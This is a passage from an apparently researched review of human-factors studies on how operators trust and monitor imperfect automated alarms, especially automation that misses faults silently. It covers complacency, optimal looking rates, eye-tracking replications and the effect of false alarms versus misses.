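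With miss-only automation, every correct alarm can strengthen the operator's reliance, and so can every quiet spell, including those in which the automation has missed a fault. Only the misses that the operator discovers can weaken it. This is an example of what psychologists call selective feedback, in which people's own choices determine which outcomes they see. A bank that lends only to people it expects to repay never finds out which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

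Computer models of reliance show where such a bias might enter. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* describes a model that bases its expectations on stored experiences, each consisting of a situation's cues, a decision and its outcome. Only decisions about using the automation add to the stored record of its reliability. The paper lists missing cues among the things that could make reliance go wrong. With miss-only automation, such a model would presumably store an undiscovered miss as a successful use of the automation. That would be worse than the bias in the formula above, which only leaves undiscovered misses out of the record.

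### What a noticed failure does to trust

Yang and colleagues measured how trust changes from one event to the next. They showed 75 adults 150 pictures for two seconds each, then kept them busy for four minutes writing about famous people. In each of the 40 trials that followed, participants had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. They made a first choice, saw an automated aid's recommendation and made a final choice. After learning whether their final answer was correct, they rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

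The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. A failure lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong, and slightly more when their first choice had been right. A success raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong. Participants therefore judged the aid partly by whether their final answer was right, and partly by comparing its performance with their own.

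If people react to misses in the same way, the misses that damage trust most should be those that end badly because the operator did not catch them. On the MATB gauges, participants had no sign that those misses had happened. The misses they did notice had usually ended well, because they had noticed them in time.

Operators' strong reaction to the failures they notice could partly make up for the ones they don't. If an operator notices a third of the misses and gives each three times the weight of a hit, the two errors cancel and the estimated hit rate is correct. If the operator still notices a third but gives each five times the weight of a hit, a true hit rate of 87.5% looks like 81%. Extra weight doesn't help an operator who notices no misses.

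Trust can also recover quickly. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, reviews work by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with pumps that sometimes failed. Trust dropped after a failure but soon rose again once the pump worked properly. A failure lowered trust considerably when it followed a reliable period, but a failure of the same size had little effect when it followed other failures. During a long run of failures, trust even began rising, perhaps because people had got used to a faulty system.

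So the assumption of perfect memory is wrong. Suppose instead that each hit moves the operator's estimate of the hit rate a tenth of the way towards 100%, and each noticed miss moves it a tenth of the way towards zero. If the true hit rate is 87.5% and the operator notices 33% of the misses, about 21 hits come between one noticed miss and the next. The estimate falls to about 89% after each noticed miss and climbs back to about 99% before the next. Its average is still around 95.5%, so forgetting does not increase the bias. But the operator is most confident after a long time without noticing a miss, and may have noticed none because he or she was not looking.

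### What people say when researchers ask

Sanchez tested the effect of recent errors directly. In the larger of two experiments, 60 younger and 60 older adults spent an hour steering a simulated agricultural vehicle by hand while an automated system warned them of deer ahead. They could press the space bar to look outside. The system made eleven errors over 240 fifteen-second events. Half the participants had ten misses and one false alarm, and the other half had ten false alarms and one miss. For some participants the errors were spread across the hour, while for others they all came in the first half or all in the second.

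People who had encountered errors more recently gave lower estimates of the system's reliability and trusted it less. Participants also looked outside more when errors continued throughout the hour than when the errors stopped halfway through, although this difference depended on the kind of error. If people relax when errors have stopped, they may well also relax when errors continue but they don't notice them.

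Participants whose system mostly missed deer trusted it less than those whose system mostly gave false alarms. They also looked outside more when it was silent. Yet the two groups gave similar estimates of their system's reliability. If misses had stayed hidden, the formula predicts that the group with mostly misses would have given higher estimates and tended to check less.

But participants in this simulation received immediate feedback, and a deer that neither they nor the system detected led to a collision. Even someone who never looked outside would learn of the system's misses. When feedback reveals every miss, D no longer limits what the operator can learn, and the apparent hit rate equals the true one. We would then expect the two groups to give similar estimates. The result is consistent with the formula, but shows that it applies only where people can overlook a miss and never hear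 of it.

According to Sanchez, people in a 2003 experiment by Dixon and Wickens underestimated the reliability of both an aid that missed faults and one that gave false alarms, and they gave the lower ratings to the one that missed faults. These results are harder to reconcile with the idea that misses stay hidden, which would lead people to overestimate the reliability of the aid that missed faults and rate it above the other. Sanchez suggests that workload might explain the ratings, since people whose aid missed faults had to keep watching the gauges and neglected some of their other tasks.

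Sanchez also describes a 2004 follow-up in which Dixon and Wickens found no difference in trust ratings between an aid whose errors were mostly misses and one whose errors were mostly false alarms. The ratings were fairly close to the aids' actual reliability. But Dixon and Wickens had told participants roughly how reliable the aid would be and whether its threshold favored misses or false alarms, so participants could have given accurate ratings without learning anything from experience.

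In a study by Johnson, also from 2004, older adults showed the reverse of the 2003 result, giving lower estimates of reliability when most of the errors were false alarms. False alarms made more work than misses in that simulation because participants had to take an extra step to check them. In both experiments, people gave the lower rating to the aid that made them work harder. People's estimates of reliability may partly reflect how much trouble the aid has caused them.

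*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* also reports that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation. It suggests that they may start out expecting machines not to make mistakes (a "perfect automation" schema) and so give each error too much weight. This would have the same effect as the extra weight in the earlier calculation. An operator could overlook most of the misses and still rate the automation too low if the few they noticed were surprising enough.

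How noticeable an error is should also matter. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain activity in people watching automated agents make mistakes, cites earlier research that found a direct link between how noticeable an automation error is and how trustworthy the automation seems. Errors are more noticeable, for example, on tasks that people could easily do themselves.

In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) study people sharing control with automated vehicles, where greater reliability promotes trust but may also make people worse at monitoring. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how people's experience with an aid, and how noticeable its errors are, affect how accurately they estimate its reliability. To test the formula, an experimenter would have to withhold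 all feedback about misses, count how many each participant caught, and check whether those who caught the fewest gave the highest reliability estimates.

### Noticing that the automation has got worse

Operators also need to know whether a system is still as reliable as it was. A sensor may wear out, or conditions may change, without any warning from the automation. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed how large a drop in reliability has to be before people report it.

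Sixty participants inspected images of smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Each completed 12 scenarios. In the training phase, usually 60 trials long, they learned the aid's reliability, which was either 75% or 90%. During the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points. Participants checked the aid's individual judgements and pressed a "Failure" button when they first thought its reliability had permanently declined.

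Tan and colleagues estimated the drop in an aid's reliability at which half of the responses would be failure reports. After 100 trials, this threshold was 2.5 percentage points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. With fewer trials, people needed a larger drop. After 60 trials, the thresholds were 6.4 and 7.1 points, which were too close to distinguish in this study.

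The fitted curves give a more favourable picture of how quickly people notice a decline after a good start than the higher threshold at 90% might suggest. The table below shows the chance, calculated from those curves, that a typical participant would have reported a failure by the end of the 100 trials.

| Actual drop in reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
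| 5 percentage points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 percentage points | 91% | 94% |

People who began with the better aid were less likely to report a five-point drop, but they were also far less likely to report a drop that had not happened. When the drop was ten points, the two groups hardly differed. Tan and colleagues suggest that high initial reliability makes people treat early errors as random variation. Often they would be right. If errors occur at random, an aid that is 90% reliable makes about ten errors in 100 trials, but seven or thirteen would not be unusual. A five-point drop adds only five more. Even someone who saw and remembered every error would sometimes be unable to tell whether the aid had become less reliable.

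The analysis does not separate misses from false alarms, so it cannot show whether a decline is harder to notice when the errors are silent. But participants were looking for a decline and checking the aid's judgements as they went, and a busy operator would have less evidence. If a miss-only monitor's hit rate falls from 90% to 85% and the operator catches only a third of the faults it misses, the number of misses the operator notices rises from about 3.3 to 5 in every 100 faults. The operator would need about three times as many faults to get evidence as strong as someone who sees every miss, which could take months where faults are rare.

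Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise an aid's past performance and show trends, to help people notice gradual decline. For miss-only automation, such a display could not rely on the monitor's log, which contains only correct alarms. Someone would first have to find the missed faults in the raw data.

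## Do operators look too rarely, or is looking away sensible?

People who overlook two-thirds of the faults that automation misses may be neglecting the gauges, or they may be attending to something more useful. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that researchers had been calling people complacent without first working out how often a good operator would have checked the gauges.

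A person can look at only one display at a time. Someone with several to watch should look most often at those where something important is likely to happen, and seldom at automation that seldom fails. Anything brief that happens between two looks goes unseen, so even the best allocation of attention will miss some failures, and a missed failure doesn't show that the operator did anything wrong. To show complacency, a researcher has to measure how often the operator looked and find that it was less often than optimal. In *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutectic Behaviour* (2003), Moray called operators complacent if they look too seldom, sceptical if they look too often, and "eutectic" if they look at the optimal rate.

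In *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, the consultancy Aerossurance quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator, and wonders whether "complacency" is just a convenient label that impatient investigators use. If an operator was already looking as often as the job allowed, a reminder to be more careful will not prevent the next accident, and someone would have to change the display, the workload or the automation instead.

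### The sampling theorem

Moray and Inagaki based their standard for how often operators should look on the sampling theorem, a result from communications engineering. If a signal contains no frequency higher than W cycles per second, regular samples at just over 2W per second are enough to reconstruct it completely. Suppose a gauge's fastest movement takes 20 seconds per cycle, so that W is 0.05. An operator who reads the gauge at regular intervals of slightly less than ten seconds loses no information. Human factors researchers had been applying this idea to people watching dials since the 1950s.

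The theorem gives the rate of looking at which an observer loses no information, but it leaves out the effort of looking and the value of the information. A cabin thermometer and an engine temperature gauge would get the same number of looks if their readings changed at the same speed. The theorem also doesn't show which displays to neglect when together they need more looks than one person can make.

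The rule also fits the MATB gauges badly, because a fault there begins abruptly, and an abrupt change has no highest frequency. A simpler rule is to look at least once every ten seconds, which is how long a fault lasts. But this rule doesn't account for how often faults occur either. The required rate is the same whether the automation misses two faults in ten minutes, seven, or none.

### What a glance is worth

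The better automation in the 1993 experiment left two faults unreported every ten minutes. In that time, an operator who glances at the gauges every ten seconds makes 60 glances and catches both faults, while one who glances every 20 seconds makes 30 and catches one on average. Both make 30 glances per fault caught. Glancing every five seconds would double the first operator's glances without catching any more faults.

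The operator should therefore look at the better automation every ten seconds if overlooking a fault is worse than making 30 glances, and never look if it is not as bad. The poorer automation left seven faults unreported, so catching each one takes only 8.6 glances. If overlooking a fault is as bad as making 20 glances, a sensible operator looks at the poorer automation every ten seconds and catches every fault it misses, but never looks at the better automation and so catches none.

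This all-or-nothing answer comes from assuming that glances are perfectly regular. A person who is busy steering looks when there is a moment to spare. If glances come at random, some fall close together and find nothing new, so each additional glance is worth less than the one before. The best rate then lies somewhere between the extremes. With N unreported faults in ten minutes, and a cost of M glances for each one overlooked,

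Best number of glances per second = ln(N × M ÷ 60) ÷ 10

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When N × M is 60 or less, the best choice is not to look.

| Cost of overlooking a fault | Best strategy with two unreported faults | Best strategy with seven unreported faults |
|---|---|---|
| 20 glances | Never look; catch none | Look every 11.8 seconds on average; catch 57% |
| 60 glances | Look every 14.4 seconds on average; catch 50% | Look every 5.1 seconds on average; catch 86% |
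| 300 glances | Look every 4.3 seconds on average; catch 90% | Look every 2.8 seconds on average; catch 97% |

In the middle row, an operator with the better automation overlooks half the faults it misses and could not do better, which illustrates Moray and Inagaki's point. The table also shows why they could not prove that participants in the complacency experiments behaved sensibly. The answer depends on M, which those experiments did not fix. An overlooked fault disappeared without penalty, and the experimenters told participants in 1993 to concentrate on the other two tasks. Someone who took that instruction seriously might reasonably have set M quite low.

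Outside the laboratory, M can be enormous. Suppose an air traffic aid misses one conflict in every 1,000 hours, and each conflict stays visible for 90 seconds. A controller who checks the radar every 90 seconds makes 40,000 glances for each missed conflict they catch. If each glance takes a second, that is about 11 hours of looking to prevent a possible collision, which is clearly worth it unless the glances take attention from something equally important.

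One result from 1993 is hard to explain if looking away is a sensible way to save effort. People caught 82% of the faults the automation missed when its hit rate alternated, but only 33% when it was constant, although on average there were equally many to find. If the constant group was looking at the right rate, the alternating group was looking far too much. A possible change in the automation's performance could justify extra looking, because a glance also helps the operator find out how good the automation is now. But participants with constant automation had some reason to look for this purpose too, since they had no guarantee that it would stay constant.

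### Where people looked when researchers repeated the experiment

The 1993 researchers watched participants' eyes only informally, on video, and saw no systematic difference between the groups. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson repeated the experiment with an eye tracker that recorded gaze direction 30 times a second, and published the results in Vincenzi's proceedings of the *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (2004). Their 24 participants, six for each reliability schedule, spent two hours on the three MATB tasks. After every half-hour, they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves. This time the instructions gave all three tasks equal importance.

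People whose automation had a constant hit rate of 87.5% caught the smallest share of the faults it missed. Having few faults to find did not fully explain this, because people whose automation alternated between hit rates caught more during the blocks when its hit rate was also 87.5%. Unlike in 1993, people whose automation had a constant hit rate of 56.25% did about as well as the alternating groups. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that some detail of their procedure differed from the original.

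Eye tracking showed that the group with the constant high hit rate also left longer gaps between looks at the gauges than any other group. Across all participants, those who left longer gaps tended to catch fewer of the faults the automation missed (a correlation of −0.57), and gap length accounted for about a third of the variation in detection. People therefore failed to detect faults in this task at least partly because they were not looking at the gauges.

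In the group with the constant high hit rate, the gaps lengthened over the first half-hour, then shortened until they were close to those of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which should get worse the longer someone works with reliable automation. It also doesn't fit the spiral in the earlier invented example, where each drop in checking led to another.

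The participants' ratings suggest a reason. Those with the constant high hit rate had the least confidence in their own monitoring, though the difference just missed statistical significance. They knew the automation was imperfect but were finding few failures, so they may have suspected that they were overlooking some. People can apparently draw conclusions from the absence of failures, at least if they have been told to expect some.

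The evidence for this recovery is weak. It comes from six people, and the test for whether the groups changed differently over time found no significant effect on the gaps between looks. A later recovery also wouldn't show that the long gaps in the first hour were reasonable, because operators could have neglected the gauges for that hour and then started checking them properly.

Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups either, which Bagheri and Jamieson counted as further evidence against complacency. But by their own estimate, the test had only a 30% chance of finding a difference. Participants who trusted the automation more looked at the gauges less often and caught fewer of the faults it missed. Trust may have reduced checking, but people who checked less also had fewer chances to see a failure that might have lowered their trust.

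### Calculating an optimal rate for the same tasks

To judge whether participants had looked too rarely, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated the benchmark that Moray and Inagaki had asked for in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, a chapter of *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development* (2004). They scored each task from 0, for perfect performance, to 1, for complete failure. For the gauges, the score was the share of the automation's misses that the operator overlooked. For the other tasks, it was the share of time that the target or the fuel was outside its limits.

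They then measured how each cost fell as people looked more often. Volunteers looked at one display at a fixed rate, in time with a metronome, while the researchers recorded their performance. A smooth curve through these results gave the cost at every other rate. Finally, allowing one look per second in total, Bagheri and Jamieson found the division of looks that made the sum of the three costs as small as possible:

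| Display | Share of looks | Time between looks |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 65% | 1.5 seconds |
| Gauges | 23% | 4.3 seconds |
| Fuel | 12% | 8.5 seconds |

These figures are for the high hit rate, and those for the low one are almost identical. By this standard, the group with the constant high hit rate looked at the gauges too seldom, while the groups with alternating automation did not differ significantly from the optimum on that task. By the eighth of twelve ten-minute blocks, the constant-high group was monitoring about as efficiently as the others. Every group also looked too little at the tracking display and too much at the fuel display.

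The model's result goes against the participants, but it cannot test Moray and Inagaki's objection that people should look less at automation that seldom fails. In the model, the hit rate makes no difference to the optimal rate of looking. This result, the model's most surprising, comes from the way penalties are defined. Overlooking every missed fault carries a total penalty of 1, whether there are two of them or seven, so a single overlooked fault counts for 3.5 times as much when the automation is good as when it is poor. If each fault had a fixed penalty instead, the whole monitoring task would matter less with the better automation, and the optimal rate of looking at the gauges would be lower.

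The model also assumes that looking at the gauges has no downside except what the operator might miss elsewhere. With no other reason to rest, the model's optimal operator uses every available second, so the figure of 4.3 seconds partly reflects spare time. Bagheri and Jamieson noted that an operator could perform almost perfectly on all three tasks at once. They described the optimum as a reference for comparing strategies, since real participants also have to look down at the keyboard. Someone who looked at the gauges every eight seconds would fall short of the optimum but might miss almost nothing.

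That spare time is also a problem for the critics, because if people could check the gauges without harming the other tasks, those tasks did not require them to look away. In both the original experiment and the repeat, participants who neglected the gauges did no better at tracking or fuel management than those who watched them, though they may have saved themselves some effort.

Bagheri and Jamieson suggested that better automation might discourage looking, even when looking takes little effort, because finding a fault rewards the operator for having looked. At the same rate of looking, an operator with the better automation finds two faults in a block where an operator with the poorer automation finds seven, and so spends far more time "looking for nothing". They suggested that less reliable automation might keep people more attentive, and questioned whether these gauges needed automating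 at all. The suggestion works for a laboratory task that leaves operators with attention to spare. In a busier job, the extra faults that the poorer automation missed could easily outnumber the extra ones that a more attentive operator caught.

The model also simplifies by assuming that operators look at regular intervals, whereas someone watching a fuel tank looks more often as the level approaches its limit. An older model by Carbonell, which Bagheri and Jamieson thought might have been more suitable, makes the time between looks depend on how close a reading is to its limit. This would help with fuel but not with the gauges, where operators get no warning of a fault.

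Later models of attention include some factors that the sampling theorem leaves out. Christopher Wickens and colleagues' SEEV model predicts where people will look from four influences: how much a display stands out (salience), how much work it takes to look at it (effort), how often something happens there (expectancy) and how much that matters (value). Ideal operators would go by expectancy and value, and treat effort only as a drawback of looking. Real operators also respond to salience. When automation misses a fault, no alert draws the eye, and a high hit rate lowers expectancy, so value is the main reason left to look.

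Recent eye-tracking work with banks of moving dials supports this broader view. People looked at the dials at rates closer to the optimal rates given by the sampling theorem when the fastest dials were in the middle of the bank than when they were at its edges, so layout explains some departures from the optimal rate. Layout cannot fully explain the MATB results, however, because moving the automated gauges to the centre of the screen did not help people catch more of the faults the automation missed.

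### Looking without noticing

All these standards count looks, based on the assumption that a person who looks at a fault will see it. James Duley and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation* (1997) by placing the automated gauges on top of the tracking display, so that anyone watching the target also had the gauges in view. Participants still overlooked faults that the automation missed.

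This result weakens the idea that people miss faults only because they are sensibly looking somewhere else. They were already looking in the right place, so they could check the pointers without moving their eyes. Checking still required attention, because a person can follow a moving target without taking in what the pointers behind it are doing. Moray and Inagaki's argument could be restated in terms of attention instead of looks, but the optimal rate would then apply to something that an eye tracker cannot record. The repeat of the 1993 experiment raises the same difficulty, because participants whose automation had a constant high hit rate eventually looked at the gauges about as often as the others but still caught significantly fewer of the faults it missed.

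Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found signs of something similar in people using an aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants followed a wrong diagnosis without checking it, but others followed it even after calling up information that contradicted it. In some cases they seemed to have discounted the information, and in others to have looked at it without taking it in.

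Where people look still matters. Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), tested experienced, fully qualified controllers on a simulation of a future system in which pilots would share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. An automated aid warned of conflicts but failed to report one. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, controllers who overlooked that conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than without it, while those who caught it had not.

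The participants were professional controllers doing a version of their own job, and the raw data they neglected were the aircraft themselves. The study also compared each controller's looking with and without the aid. But looking less with the aid is not necessarily looking too little. An aid that finds most conflicts is supposed to free the controller for other work, and a controller who looked as often as before would get little benefit from it. The researchers also grouped the controllers by whether they had caught the conflict, so other differences between them may have contributed. The eye movements explain how some controllers missed the conflict, but calling those controllers complacent would require knowing how much looking was enough.

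### Checking against a defined standard

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) avoided having to choose a rate by giving people something definite to check. In their experiment, 24 participants supervised a simulated life-support system. When something broke down, an automated aid raised the alarm and diagnosed the fault, for example as a leaking valve. Participants could check the diagnosis against the system's readings before acting on it.

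Manzey and colleagues, who used essentially the same simulation, explain how it can measure whether participants check a diagnosis. Each fault has its own symptoms, and for most faults two to four specific readings are enough to confirm or reject the diagnosis. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, then appears for ten seconds. The click record therefore shows whether a participant opened every reading needed to verify a diagnosis. Anyone who accepted a diagnosis without opening all of them could not have known it was right.

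By this standard, participants checked too little. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% followed it, generally those who had been accepting its diagnoses without proper checks. In another experiment by the same group, with Elepfandt in place of Hüper, 75% followed the wrong diagnosis. People who had checked all the necessary readings seldom made this error.

The method answers much of Moray and Inagaki's objection because it sets the standard in advance and measures checking directly, instead of relying on how many errors people caught. But like the sampling theorem, the standard specifies only how much information a person needs to be certain, not whether certainty is worth the effort.

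In the simulation that Manzey and colleagues describe, a repair took 60 seconds, during which the operator controlled the affected part by hand. If the repair was the wrong one, the warning light stayed red and the operator had to try again. Suppose that checking a diagnosis took 20 seconds and that the aid was wrong once in ten times. Checking ten diagnoses would take 200 seconds and would save one 60-second repair, plus the time needed to find the right one. An operator who only wanted to save time might do better to accept each diagnosis and see whether the light turned green. In a real spacecraft, a wrong repair could have much worse consequences than a lost minute, so participants who had been asked to act as if the danger were real would have good reason to check.

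A larger obstacle to applying the result to miss-only automation is that the aid's errors were wrong diagnoses accompanied by an alarm. Participants knew that something had broken and when, and they had a specific claim to verify. When they followed a wrong diagnosis, they made a commission error, meaning they acted on incorrect advice. An operator who makes an omission error has had no alarm to prompt a check.

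An operator can fully check a diagnosis by opening a few readings once, but checking the automation's silence would mean rereading the gauges for as long as the silence lasted. To apply the same method to miss-only automation, a researcher would have to specify how often the operator should repeat the check, which is possible only after deciding how much each glance and each overlooked fault counts against the operator. Giving participants points for their tracking and deducting points for every overlooked fault would settle this. The researcher could then calculate the best rate of looking for each hit rate and see whether people looked less often than that.

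## Would occasional false alarms make operators more watchful?

A false alarm prompts the operator to check the gauges and shows that the automation makes mistakes. Operators who get a few false alarms might therefore monitor the raw data more closely than operators whose alarms are always right. If so, eliminating false alarms would also make operators less watchful.

Meyer's theory of warnings, from papers of 2001 and 2004, predicts that false alarms would not make operators watch the gauges more closely between alarms. They would only make operators respond to alarms more slowly or less often. In the theory, false alarms lower only compliance, the readiness to respond to an alarm, and misses lower only reliance, the trust that no alarm means no fault.

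This prediction assumes that the operator knows both predictive values. An operator who doesn't could draw either of two conclusions from a false alarm. One is that the detector is bad at telling faults from noise and so probably misses faults too, which is a reason to watch the gauges when there is no alarm. The other is that the detector's threshold is low and so it probably misses very few faults, which is a reason to watch them less.

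There is also an arithmetical link between false alarms and silence. If F is the share of fault-free cases in which the automation gives a false alarm, then

Negative predictive value = (1 − p)(1 − F) ÷ [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]

Each false alarm replaces a correct silence, so misses make up a larger share of silences. The effect is negligible when faults are rare, but it can be substantial in experiments where half the trials contain a fault. In such an experiment, if the automation detects 80% of faults, silence is right 83% of the time with no false alarms and 75% of the time with false alarms in 40% of fault-free trials. Adding false alarms without changing the number of misses therefore also makes silence less trustworthy, and a rational operator would check more.

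### Only misses against only false alarms

In most early experiments on this question, each participant experienced only two or three errors of the main kind. Dixon and colleagues gave participants more than 30, in a study they reported in 2006 and published as a journal article in 2007. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a gauge designed to be hard to read, with a bar showing thousands and a needle showing hundreds. Each 30-second trial had a new safe value and permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, and students had to press a key if the reading went outside that range.

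Students did 20 practice trials and then 80 real ones, half of which contained a fault. Faults began 5 to 12 seconds into a trial and lasted until the student caught them or the trial ended, so students always had at least 18 seconds to respond. One group had no aid. A second had a perfect aid, which played a recorded voice whenever there was a fault. The other two groups had the aids already described, one that missed 32 of the 40 faults and one that gave 32 false alarms.

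| | No aid | Perfect aid | Miss-only aid | Aid with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were right | – | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Silences that were right | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Students' sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.61 | 2.04 |
| Average response time, all faults | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 0.88 s | 1.91 s |
| Average response time after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 s | 0.37 s | 1.69 s |

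Students with the miss-only aid caught about 95% of the faults it missed, or roughly 30 of the 32. Some of that success came from pressing the key more readily, since they also reported a fault in 18% of the fault-free trials, compared with 7% for users of the perfect aid. Students with the miss-only aid acted on every alarm, as quickly as users of the perfect aid did. As Meyer had predicted, misses lowered reliance but did not affect compliance.

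The aid with false alarms did more harm than the miss-only aid. Its users took more than four times as long to respond to correct alarms, and they acted on 93% of them, compared with 100% for users of the miss-only aid. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms, which explains most of their lower sensitivity score, because both groups caught well over 90% of the faults.

False alarms also seemed to lower reliance, which Meyer's theory does not predict. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error only in the opening seconds of each trial, before any fault or alarm, when a student who relied on the aid could ignore the gauge. The average error was 243 for the group with false alarms and 182 for the miss-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dixon and colleagues list averages of 98 for students without an aid and 131 for those with the perfect aid, but they describe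 the perfect aid as improving tracking, so the two figures were probably swapped. Students whose aid gave false alarms also tracked worse than users of the perfect aid in trials with no fault and no alarm.

These students were apparently watching the gauge while their aid was silent, when there was nothing to find. Because the aid never missed a fault, the experiment can't show whether the extra attention would have helped them catch one. It also doesn't show that false alarms make people more watchful than misses do, since the miss-only group was watching too, with good results.

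The 95% is far above the 33% that Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993, and the conditions explain much of the gap. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect. After every trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student's answer was right, so students found out about every miss, whereas misses on the MATB gauges could stay hidden. The aid missed a fault in 40% of trials, which gave the students constant practice and a strong reason to look. The later experiment shows that people can stay attentive when automation only misses faults, but we can infer little from it about an operator who encounters one miss a month and may never learn of it.

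### Where pilots looked

The question had already come up in several simulated drone flights run by the same University of Illinois researchers. In the first, published by Dixon and Wickens in 2006, pilots flew ten missions with ten system failures, and the imperfect aids made either five misses or five false alarms. Schuler's summary is that the two kinds of error had largely separate effects. Dixon and colleagues thought instead that false alarms appeared, in the same data, to lower both compliance and reliance, but that the measure of performance on the other tasks was too weak to settle it.

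Tracking error is an indirect measure of attention. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded eye movements instead. Student pilots flew a drone between targets, searched the ground for camouflaged objects and monitored gauges for ten system failures. One imperfect aid missed three failures and gave one false alarm, while the other missed one failure and gave three false alarms. As before, the pilots knew which kind of error to expect more often. Each failure lasted 30 seconds, after which a red flash and a loud alarm alerted any pilot who had overlooked it.

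| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges in quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Time to first look at the gauges in busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures caught in busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

(The times to first look run from the alert, or from the failure itself for pilots without an aid.)

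Pilots with either imperfect aid watched the gauges more than pilots with the perfect aid did. The increase was much larger with the aid that mostly missed failures, whose users watched the gauges even more than pilots with no aid. Users of the other aid looked at the gauges about as much as unaided pilots, although it reported nearly every failure. Wickens and colleagues suspected that its false alarms had made pilots distrust it in general. But the aid did miss one failure in ten, so its users had some reason to look.

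In quiet periods every group caught every failure, so the extra watching brought no measurable benefit. In busy periods pilots with either imperfect aid did much worse than pilots with no aid. The aid with mostly false alarms reported nine of the ten failures, yet its users caught fewer than half of those that occurred while they were busy. When they did respond, they took much longer to do so than to look, apparently because they were checking the gauges to make sure the alarm was real. The groups were small, with about eight pilots in most comparisons, and each pilot met only ten failures, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than their order.

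Sanchez found a similar result with a simulated farm vehicle, where people checked more during silence when the errors were mostly misses. Sanchez concluded that people develop different patterns of reliance depending on the kind of error and on whether the automation is giving an alarm or is silent.

Wickens and Colcombe found evidence that pilots watched less when false alarms were more common. When they lowered the threshold of a cockpit traffic alert, so that it missed fewer conflicts but gave more false alarms, the pilots' tracking error fell by about a tenth. They inferred that pilots were relying more on the alert's silence and spending less time checking the traffic display. With a simple on–off alert, response times supported this interpretation, because a pilot who relies on silence should be slow to notice a conflict that the alert has missed. (One sentence in their discussion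 gives the opposite direction for these response times, which appears to be a slip.) With an alert that had an extra middle level of warning, there was a slight trend the other way.

Wickens and Colcombe changed both error rates at once, as moving a threshold does. The drop in misses could easily have outweighed any distrust that the extra false alarms caused. They also compared two separate experiments with twelve pilots each. But their result is the relevant one for a designer who can only choose where to set the threshold. If that designer lowers it, operators who respond to the drop in misses will watch less. The pilots also became much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, with a sensitivity of 3.38 instead of 1.89, which Wickens and Colcombe could only partly explain.

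A more recent driving experiment measured trust instead of attention. Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, analysed data from 59 students who played Tetris while a simulated car drove itself. The car was supposed to ask them to take over at eight points. For one group all eight requests were justified, for another four were false, and for a third the car failed to ask at four of the hazards. The students rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. Their average rating was 7.97 when all the requests were justified, 7.70 with false requests and 5.60 with misses.

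Half of the requests in the second group were false, yet trust barely changed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that false alarms destroy trust in a system as a whole. A false request perhaps only interrupted these drivers' game briefly, whereas a miss left the car heading for an obstacle. In a statistical model based on the first and third groups, Ayoub and colleagues also found that frequent looks at the road ahead were associated with low trust. Noticing misses may therefore make people watch the road more, but the model does not establish cause and did not include the group with false requests.

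### Why false alarms might spoil trust in silence

In Meyer's theory, operators form separate opinions of an aid's alarms and its silence. If they instead hold a single opinion of the whole machine, any error they notice will make them depend on it less in every respect. Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms might have this broad effect because they are conspicuous and annoying, and so lead operators to see the aid as error-prone.

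They also considered whether the number of interruptions could have hurt tracking. A voice draws attention whether or not there is a fault, and students in the false-alarm group heard 72 alerts in 80 trials, compared with 40 with the perfect aid and 8 with the miss-only aid. To test this, an experimenter would have to give every group the same number of sounds.

Alternatively, the students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert. This would have made sense because an alert came in nine trials out of ten and was wrong almost half the time, so they nearly always had to read the gauge eventually. Each trial also set a new safe value and range, which they could learn in advance. Dixon and colleagues doubted this explanation because these students took longer than the other groups to respond once the alert came. But the needle kept moving, so an early look could not replace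 the final reading. If the students were preparing, they looked early to help them judge the next alert, and they still trusted the automation when it was silent.

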